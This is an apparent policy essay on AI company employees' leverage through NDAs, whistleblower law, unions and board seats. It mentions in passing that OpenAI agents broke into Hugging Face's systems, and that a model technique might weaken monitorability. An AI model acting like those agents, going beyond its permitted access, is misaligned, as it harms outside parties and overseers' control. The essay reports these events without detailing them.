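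But Liguori resigned over Project Nimbus and the Pentagon deal, and Google has changed neither. She said in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) that the limits people imagine differ from "the real boundaries". That was true for her, but someone who attracted less attention might be less safe, because suing them would embarrass Google less.

Researchers could also use Google's partial change to test whether the clause silenced people. They could compare people who joined DeepMind's London office shortly before the contracts changed with people who joined shortly after, and measure how often each group speaks publicly about it after leaving. If both groups are equally quiet, something else is stopping them, such as loyalty or the hope of another job in the industry.

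DeepMind also uses non-compete clauses, which stop some people from joining a rival for a period after they leave. Google told Business Insider that it used them "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Unlike courts in California, British courts can enforce such clauses if the terms are reasonable. A London researcher's threat to leave for Anthropic is therefore less convincing than the same threat from a colleague in California.

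### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot bad behaviour. Wang managed safety programmes, and the three say she coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularised.

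OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Early reports suggested that some of the material had gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). On 9 October OpenAI added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose what each person had done or link the dismissals to METR.

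The researchers gave their side in posts on X and in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October. They addressed it to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" and that he had tried to follow the policies that existed at the time.
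- **Wang** said that OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been using the account for recruiting, with permission, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It did not, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** said he had discussed his work with other companies with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

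They also denied leaking information to the press. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. The three wrote that they did not know who the source was, and that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, but OpenAI had never asked them about it.

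The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against sending confidential material outside the company but no clear rule about what an employee could tell an investigator the company had invited in.

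Even proof that the researchers broke a rule would not show why OpenAI dismissed them, because a company can enforce a rule against a critic after overlooking the same breach by someone else. The best evidence would be how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it had dismissed them too, as would Balesni's if OpenAI had only given them a warning.

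The same difficulty arose in January 2021 with Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team. Fortune (2021) reported that Google had locked her out of its network and said her account had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts. Mitchell had been publicly criticising Google over the departure of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Google dismissed her in February. Outsiders knew about her criticism and Google's accusation but could not see the files.

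OpenAI's safety committees could examine the evidence without publishing it. They would need the written policies in force that summer, the messages to METR and the records of earlier disciplinary cases. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to avoid making its models harder to monitor, to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They did not ask for a review of the evidence or for their jobs back.

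The researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan of the 2023 revolt, but their colleagues' response was much weaker this time. Forlini described continuing arguments inside the company, which sent staff a memo about the dismissals. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", but Chan's report describes no petition, walkout or threat to quit. In November, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* mentioned recent resignations from OpenAI over its handling of AI, but did not connect them to the dismissals.

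Unlike in 2023, the staff had no collective job offer and the chief executive was on the other side.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost its main technical contact with METR and one of the people trying to negotiate limits with its rivals. The remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs over information, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't tell them exactly what those colleagues did wrong. For a researcher who wants to send METR a document, the cautious choice is now to send less. Outsiders will find that hard to detect, although METR could report whether OpenAI's staff still answer its questions as freely as they did in the summer.

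### What whistleblower law protects

In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was among them, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and few laws yet covered the risks that worried them.

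The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people have earned.
- Staff can report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former staff can discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

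The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* argued that people had left OpenAI because they feared it might overlook future dangers, not because of a secret, unsafe breakthrough. An employee with such a fear may be right and still have no particular incident to report.

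California adopted part of this programme in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of companies that train the largest models, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected when they report a concern, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

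SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so many objections to the Pentagon's use of AI fall outside it.

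| What an employee does | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial |
| The tester tells a newspaper | No |
| The tester tells an outside evaluator such as METR | No, unless the evaluator is also a public authority |
| An engineer who works on electricity grids tells the attorney general | Probably not, because assessing such risks is not part of the job |
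| The tester campaigns against a lawful military contract | No |

Other laws fill some of these gaps. California protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their managers, and federal law forbids contracts that stop people from reporting securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This burden would help a safety researcher whose employer produced a pretext for the dismissal. It might not help Korbak, who worked on safety. He says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which is not on the law's list of recipients. Even a successful report may not stop a release. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million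 per violation, a small amount for a company worth hundreds of billions.

Federal protection specifically for AI workers in the United States is still a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect workers who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and they could not sign these rights away.

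British law, which applies to Liguori, voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, even after the worker leaves. For a disclosure to qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show something such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press.

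Liguori told Ette Media that Google's own staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that Project Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations. She also said "I'm so disgusted by Google". Google could object to both statements under the clause in her contract, but a tribunal might decide that the law protects only the first, because it is information and the second is an opinion about the company's choices.

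There is a good reason to treat reporting a danger differently from opposing a lawful decision. Regulators and the public cannot respond to a danger they don't know about, whereas anyone can oppose a contract once it is public. A company would also find it hard to operate if it could never dismiss employees who refused to accept its lawful decisions. But this argument applies only to current employees, so it cannot justify a lifelong ban on criticism by former employees, whose work the company no longer directs or pays for. Confidentiality clauses already protect the company's secrets, so such a ban mainly protects its reputation.

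## Whether unions and law can make employee views binding

An executive has assured DeepMind's former employees that Google will not sue them for criticising it, but a later executive could change that policy. Much of what AI company staff have won also depends on leaders choosing to keep it. Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons in 2025, and DeepMind's first ethics board met only once. If leaders can withdraw any voluntary concession, employees should use their leverage to obtain rights that a court or regulator will enforce.

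A company has a financial reason to keep a voluntary promise only while breaking it would cost more than it would bring in. Suppose dropping a pledge not to build weapons would drive away staff worth $300 million and win contracts worth $50 million. The company would keep the pledge. If seven years later dropping it would cost $100 million in departures and win $500 million in contracts, the company would drop it. An enforceable right would still protect employees then, because its enforcement would not depend on how many of them would quit.

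But employees must first win such rights, and British and American law helps them bargain over pay much more than over what their company sells. Binding rights can also expire. American union contracts usually last only a few years, while Google kept its voluntary pledge for more than six.

### The union drive at DeepMind

Employees at DeepMind's London office have come closer to winning the legal right to bargain than staff at any other leading AI laboratory. They began organising in February 2025, after Google removed the weapons pledge. On 5 May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek union recognition.

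Some reports wrongly describe the 98 percent as a share of the whole London office. Only CWU members could vote, and the union's announcement did not give the number who did. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. People who have already joined a union are likely to want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff want.

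The CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly as representatives of about 1,000 employees. The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. One employee added further demands in WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, including more openness about how customers would use DeepMind's technology and some assurance about layoffs caused by automation.

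Google rejected the request on 19 May. Muvija M reports in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) that the company declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but offered to meet the unions through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer and said it expected a formal ballot within months.

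After the talks failed, the two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that decides recognition disputes in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, quoted a CWU official complaining that Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

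The application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles according to Bot Mutiny, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. The committee normally has ten working days to accept or reject an application, but it can take longer. In this case the ten days ended on 26 November. On 1 December Steinhorn said the ballot was coming soon. The organisers hoped that more than half of the office would vote. Until the unions win, Google has no legal duty to bargain with them.

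The same unions had already brought a case over Google UK, the company's wider British business, and the committee published a progress document on it in November 2025 (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025). The following May, DeepMind told Nolan that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union. The earlier case could still matter, because once the committee accepts an application, the same union cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years. The unions would then have to show that DeepMind's staff are a different group.

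### How a British union wins recognition

An employer in Britain can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition. The procedure below comes from the committee's guide *Statutory Recognition*, which covers applications received from 30 October 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The union asks an employer with at least 21 workers to recognise it for a defined group | 10 working days to reply |
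| Talks | If the employer is willing, the two sides negotiate | 20 more working days |
| Application | The committee checks that at least 10 percent of the group belong to the union, among other tests | 10 working days |
| Bargaining unit | The two sides agree whom the union would represent, or the committee decides | 20 working days to agree, then 10 to decide |
| Support | The committee normally recognises a union that most of the unit have joined, and otherwise holds a secret ballot | 20 working days to hold a ballot after appointing someone to run it |
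| Method | The two sides agree how they will bargain, or the committee imposes a procedure | 30 working days to agree, then 20 with the committee's help |

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made union recognition easier to win. Before 6 April 2026, a union had to show at the start that most of the workers it wanted to represent would probably support recognition. It then needed a majority of the votes cast, including votes from at least 40 percent of the whole group. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the initial test and the 40 percent threshold have been removed. In a group of 1,200 workers, a union used to need at least 480 votes, but it can now win with 151 if only 300 people vote.

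The unions need 120 members among those 1,200 people for the committee to accept their application. Ministers can lower the requirement from 10 percent to as little as 2 percent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026), but they had not done so when the October rules took effect.

The choice of bargaining unit could decide the result. If the committee chose a unit of all 7,000 or so Google employees in Britain, the unions would need 700 members and would have to win over many people who have never worked at DeepMind. The committee must give priority to whether a unit is compatible with effective management. It does not usually have to decide the unit, though. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025 26* records 76 recognition applications in the year and 13 cases in which the committee decided the unit. The committee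 accepted the union's proposal in nine of those cases.

The CWU's technology branch was in a similar dispute that autumn over British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether to include managers in the bargaining unit. The same disagreement could arise at DeepMind over researchers who lead teams.

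Enthusiastic organisers can also misjudge their colleagues. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge. All 88 eligible workers voted, 71 against recognition, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). The case took over a year, partly because of disputes about the union's access to staff and its complaints of unfair practices, which the committee rejected. Shop workers may have different reasons from AI researchers for voting no, but the result is a reason not to treat a vote of union members as a forecast of how all staff would vote. If DeepMind's staff voted no, the unions would have to wait three years before trying again with substantially the same group.

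Another union, Prospect, is now recruiting at Google. On 2 November 2026 it announced an agreement to meet Google's British employees at the company's offices and online. A new legal right of access had taken effect three days earlier, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect had reached a similar agreement with Meta in September. A Google spokesperson said the company had acted to "comply with the new UK workplace legislation" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

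Access lets Prospect explain the benefits of joining the union but does not give it recognition. It must still recruit enough members to seek bargaining rights, which it hopes to use partly to influence how Google introduces AI at work.

Prospect's arrival could complicate the DeepMind case, because the committee cannot accept an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for anyone in the proposed unit. Google could therefore block the CWU and Unite's application by voluntarily recognising Prospect for some of the same employees before the committee accepts it. There is no sign that Google plans to do this.

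### Pay, hours and holidays

Even if the unions win the ballot, the law will not make Google discuss its military contracts. Imposed recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else both sides agree to include. It also gives the union a right to be consulted about training. Steinhorn reported that DeepMind has already told staff they cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on. DeepMind's statement is largely correct about what the law requires.

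The unions know about this limit. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked employees to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" and did not mention armies or ethics, so an employee who approves of the company's work for the Pentagon could reasonably sign it to get a pay rise.

The law does not guarantee a pay rise either. If the committee imposes a bargaining procedure, a court can order Google to follow it, and ignoring that order would be contempt of court. But the procedure only governs how the two sides make and discuss proposals, so Google could attend every meeting, consider every claim and still refuse to raise pay.

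The unions would have to persuade Google to make military work a subject for bargaining. They might do that by accepting a smaller pay rise in return. An extra £20,000 a year for each of 1,200 employees would cost Google £24 million annually. Google might prefer a smaller rise and an ethics body, especially if it expected the body to be harmless. The unions would therefore need to settle the body's powers before giving up any money, since a committee that could only advise might achieve as little as DeepMind's first ethics board.

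They would also need to choose the agreement's legal form carefully. British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally enforceable unless it states in writing that the parties intend it to be. Terms about an individual's pay or duties can also become binding as part of each employee's contract. That works well for a right to refuse an assignment but poorly for an ethics body, which does not belong to any one employee. An agreement with the British employer might also not bind its American parent, which decides what to sell to the Pentagon.

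Employees could seek information without winning union recognition. British regulations let 2 percent of a company's employees, with a minimum of 15 people, request a formal system through which management must inform and consult staff. At Google UK that would be about 140 people, though more might have to support the request if Google already had a suitable agreement. The system covers the company's likely development and major changes to how people work. Managers can withhold information that would seriously harm the business, and the maximum fine for breaking the rules is only £75,000. Employees might learn about some plans early enough to object, but they would not be able to veto them.

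### A right to refuse work

The demand for an individual right to refuse work would require less of Google than the demand to end its contracts. An engineer could decline an assignment without losing her job, but managers could give it to someone else. If a project needed 20 people from an office of 1,200, and 15 percent of the office refused, managers would still have 1,020 people to choose from.

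The right to refuse would constrain leadership mainly when the people who refused had rare skills. If only six engineers could adapt a model for a classified network and five declined, Google would have to delay the work or train or hire replacements. In the bargaining model, refusing would cost the engineers much less than resigning because they would keep their pay and stock, so more of them would refuse. The company would lose their work on one project but keep them as employees.

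A right to refuse military work would be difficult to write for people who build general-purpose AI. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images may help both doctors and drone operators. A right to refuse only work done specifically for an army would not cover much of what worries her, but a right to refuse anything an army might later use would let her refuse most of her job.

Britain's Abortion Act 1967 allows people with a conscientious objection to refuse to participate in an abortion. Two midwives in Glasgow argued that they could also refuse to supervise the staff who provided the care. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the right covered only hands-on participation. A similar clause for AI engineers would have to specify whether training the underlying model counts as participation. Otherwise, a court might interpret the clause narrowly.

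An AI company could test the effect of a right to refuse work by recording each refusal, the reason for it and what happened to the work. If refusals repeatedly delayed or changed projects, employees would have gained influence over leadership, but if the company always found someone else within a week, the right would have protected only their consciences. The records should also show whether people who refused later received worse assignments or smaller bonuses, since that could make others afraid to use the right.

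### What a strike could add

A union in Britain can call a lawful strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must ballot its members, give the employer notice and have a dispute mainly about employment, such as pay, discipline or who does which work. Changes in February 2026 repealed most of a 2016 law that had added restrictions on strikes, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

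A strike solely to make Google cancel a military contract might be unlawful, because a court could consider it a political dispute. The closest precedent is from 1977, when a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not an employment dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

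The DeepMind organisers' demand for a right to refuse work resembles the term that Denning described. The demand might not satisfy the law, however, because a judge in a later case warned that unions cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into an employment dispute just by demanding a new contract term. DeepMind's engineers would have a better argument than most because they object to the use of their own work, but their argument would be weaker if the union used its leaflets only to call for an end to the war in Gaza.

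The secret "research strikes" that some DeepMind employees were considering would not have this protection. People who quietly do less work without a ballot or notice are probably breaking their contracts, and Google could discipline those it caught.

An open strike could give the unions leverage over subjects that the committee cannot force Google to discuss. Sofia Liguori, who was part of the union effort before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI systems need constant maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes". That is plausible for a team that keeps Gemini running, but a strike by 600 people in London would leave most of DeepMind's staff at work, so its effect would depend on which 600 took part. The unions could also strike over pay, where their legal position would be much safer, and offer to settle for less money in return for an ethics clause.

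Steinhorn reported that DeepMind's managers had been cautious in opposing the union and were worried about losing scarce researchers. So the union may already have some influence, but it comes from the threat that employees will leave, which they could make without a union. The union does make it easier for employees to act together and to turn a concession into a written agreement.

### What American law protects

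American employees have a right to act together even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for employees' "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers without a union who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. The same protection helped Google's staff in a dispute over whether they could discuss the company's antitrust case. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, argued that penalties in the case could affect employees' work "dramatically", according to its parent union, the Communications Workers of America.

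The law protects employees' action only if it is reasonably connected to their own working conditions. Engineers who demand more staff because they cannot test a model safely within their working hours have a fairly strong claim to protection, while those who object only to a foreign army's use of the model have a weak one. Employees can also lose protection because of how they protest. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An AI researcher who publicly calls a model dangerous without connecting this to working conditions could lose protection in the same way.

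The Act also excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone who can use independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or take certain similar actions, on the employer's behalf. A job title doesn't decide who is a supervisor, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may still be protected. But many senior researchers choose who joins their teams and what those people work on, so they may count as supervisors. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. The Act may therefore not protect the people an AI company would find hardest to replace. If they joined a junior colleague's protest, the company could usually dismiss them without breaking the Act.

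A union that wins an election among the remaining employees can make the company bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This scope is broader than Britain's list of three subjects, but the Supreme Court limited it in *First National Maintenance Corporation v. NLRB* (1981).

First National Maintenance supplied cleaners to a nursing home in Brooklyn. After a disagreement over its fee, it ended the contract and dismissed its 35 employees there. They had recently chosen a union, which asked to negotiate over the decision. The company refused, and the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in its favor.

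The court said employers must bargain over matters such as work rules and the order of layoffs, which are almost entirely about their relationship with employees. They need not bargain over choices such as advertising, finance, or "product type and design", which affect employees only indirectly. Closing part of a business falls in between, because it ends people's jobs but may have nothing to do with their pay or conduct. The court weighed the likely benefit of bargaining over such decisions against the burden on the business, and concluded that the company could close the Brooklyn operation without negotiating. It still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay.

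Releasing an AI model or selling one to an army looks very much like a choice of product. A union could raise either subject, but the company could decline to discuss it, and the union could not lawfully hold up a contract over it. The company is more likely to have to discuss a rule against punishing employees who refuse military work, because that rule concerns employees' duties and discipline.

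| Demand | Britain, after imposed recognition | United States, after a union wins an election |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | The employer must bargain | The employer must bargain |
| No punishment for refusing military work | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | The employer probably must bargain, though an AI case would be new |
| An independent ethics body | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Probably only if the employer agrees to discuss it |
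| An end to a military contract | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Almost certainly only if the employer agrees, apart from the effects on jobs |

In both countries, then, employees would do better to bargain over the work each of them has to do than over what the company sells. But American unions usually have to promise not to strike while a contract is in force, and companies may permanently replace people who strike over pay or similar demands. A company would find it hard to replace a leading AI researcher, but the law would let it try.

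### The Alphabet Workers Union

Very few American technology workers have tested these rights through a union. Steinhorn cited official figures showing that 3.7 percent of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one. The best-known union at a major AI company is the Alphabet Workers Union, which more than 200 Google employees launched in January 2021. It was open to anyone working for Alphabet, including temporary staff and contractors employed by other companies, and did not begin by seeking an election to represent a defined bargaining unit.

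Alphabet does not recognise the union for bargaining, so it has no duty to negotiate with the union over its members' jobs in general. The union can still publicise complaints, help people organise and bring cases to the National Labor Relations Board, as it did over the antitrust gag.

The union has won recognised bargaining rights for some contractors. In December 2024 about 25 writers, design analysts and others who worked on Google's help pages ratified an agreement with their employer, the consulting company Accenture. The agreement included protections on remote work and workplace surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). These rights are enforceable but, as expected under the law, they concern the employees' own working conditions.

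The contractors also wanted to bargain with Google, which they said controlled their work. On 8 April 2026 the labour board found that Google had broken the law by refusing to join the negotiations, the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) announced. The board treated Google and Accenture as joint employers. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* noted that a board official had certified the contractors' union election in 2023, and more than two years later Google could still contest the ruling. A right that takes that long to enforce would do little for engineers trying to stop a model release planned for next month.

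The Alphabet Workers Union has had no visible effect on Google's military work. Its elected board said in *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) that it was "deeply troubled" by a plan to supply Gemini to the department's 3 million personnel. Google signed its classified contract the following April. A recognised union would have had more power over pay, but under *First National Maintenance* it probably could not have made Google negotiate over that contract either.

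### Employees on the board

Under codetermination, employee directors can discuss a company's products and customers as well as pay. At most German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, the law gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. At larger companies, employees have half the seats, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

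The effect of these seats is hard to measure because companies that have them tend to be larger and more unionised than companies that don't. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining addressed this problem by comparing German companies founded shortly before and shortly after a reform in August 1994. Until then, Germany required even small stock corporations to give employees a third of the board seats. The reform exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees, while most existing companies had to keep their employee directors. The economists also checked their results against another type of company that the reform did not affect.

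The study found that companies with employee directors built up more capital, although many economists had expected such directors to push up wages and so discourage owners from investing. These companies also outsourced less of their work. The directors did not raise wages or win employees a larger share of profits, and they had no clear effect on profitability.

Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a weaker system in *Voice at Work*. From 1991, Finnish companies with at least 150 employees had to give staff representation on a board or similar body if staff asked for it. The representatives usually had about a fifth of the seats. The study compared companies above and below the size threshold, before and after the law. Productivity and companies' chances of survival rose slightly. Job quality improved a little at most, and employees were no less likely to quit.

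The result on quitting is a problem for Freeman and Medoff's theory that employees quit less when they have a voice. Employees may not have felt that a few board seats gave them much of one. The Finnish study's interviews and surveys support this explanation. They suggested that the representatives mainly helped managers and staff share information and did little to increase employees' power.

These studies weaken Hansmann's warning that employee participation makes companies decide badly, at least when employees have a minority of the votes. They also give little reason to expect that a few employee directors would transform an AI company. Neither study measured whether employee directors stopped a company from selling a dangerous product or accepting a controversial customer, so they might still affect those decisions. German and Finnish companies in the 1990s also had few employees who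 were as hard to replace as a leading AI researcher.

Even as a minority, employee directors can change a board's decision when the other directors are divided. On a board of six with no employees, delaying a model release takes four votes. If three employee directors joined and all supported the delay, it would take five votes out of nine, so only two of the original six would have to agree. If all six opposed the delay, the employee directors would lose.

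Lawmakers or founders could give a minority more power by requiring a larger majority for particular decisions. At Volkswagen, for example, German law requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a factory, and employees hold half the seats, so they can block either. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018 that employees elect at least 40 percent of directors at very large companies, and that political spending need the approval of 75 percent of directors. Together, these rules would have let employee directors veto political spending. Congress did not pass the bill.

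An AI company could apply the same idea to military contracts or to releasing a model that had failed a safety test. Three employee directors on a board of nine could together block a decision that required seven votes, but not one that required two-thirds, because the other six directors make up exactly two-thirds of the board.

Such a veto would bind executives, but employee directors might not use it to restrain them. The whole staff would elect these directors, including salespeople with targets to meet and engineers with unvested stock, so the directors might approve a contract that safety researchers opposed. They would also have a legal duty to act in the company's interests and keep its secrets. An employee director at Google might have learned about the Pentagon contract before the company signed it, but been unable to tell the colleagues who were still being assured that it would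 not happen.

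## Whether automated research will remove employees' leverage

Most of the influence employees have depends on their company needing them, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can do employees' work. Employee directors, however, would keep their votes even if the company no longer needed the people who elected them.

As Garrison Lovely has warned, a threat to resign would lose most of its force if AI agents could continue the work. Refusing an assignment would achieve even less, because a manager could immediately give it to an agent.

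Employees could lose much of their leverage well before AI can replace them completely. Suppose a walkout by 100 researchers would stop work on a company's next model for six months, the time it takes to hire and train replacements. If AI agents could do two-thirds of the work in the meantime, the model would be only two months late. If each month of delay costs $100 million, the walkout would cost the company $200 million instead of $600 million, even though it would still have to hire replacements.

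### Fewer people, each harder to replace

Automation can also make the remaining people more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer explained why in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a product fails unless every task goes well, doing some tasks better makes it more important to do the others well.

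The table below shows a hypothetical project that once needed 100 people with equal shares of the work. As AI takes over more tasks, the project needs fewer people, but the AI's work has to wait for theirs.

| Share of tasks AI can do | People still needed | Slowdown if one of them leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1% |
| 50% | 50 | 2% |
| 80% | 20 | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

On these assumptions, each person's leverage grows until AI can do almost everything, and then disappears. Five people can also agree on a demand more easily than 100 can.

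But the company chooses which five to keep, and it may prefer people who rarely object. It can afford to pay them very well, since paying each of them $20 million would cost only $100 million. The table also leaves out the 95 former colleagues, some of whom know the project and would like their jobs back.

Meta took a step in this direction in October 2025, when it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared a new team of highly paid researchers. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing".

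### How far research still depends on people

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

A walkout would therefore disrupt most of DeepMind's coding, at least at first. Its length would depend on how much time engineers spend steering agents, which a count of changes doesn't measure. DeepMind needs nearly all its engineers if each usually spends a week correcting an agent's work, but if they usually approve a plan in two minutes, a few managers could approve the plans for a whole department.

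On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build its successors. Both accounts could be accurate. AI may save researchers effort at many stages without speeding up the whole process much, if experiments still have to wait for computer chips or for someone to decide what to try next.

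Anthropic and OpenAI have reported more automation. Anthropic said in June, according to The Decoder, that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. But in Anthropic's figure, choosing a minor setting counts as much as choosing a new research programme, and Anthropic said Claude could handle the incremental work *between* major changes of approach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that no model in the family had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

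Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to match the gains from a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain, but its method was slow. Given similar running time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

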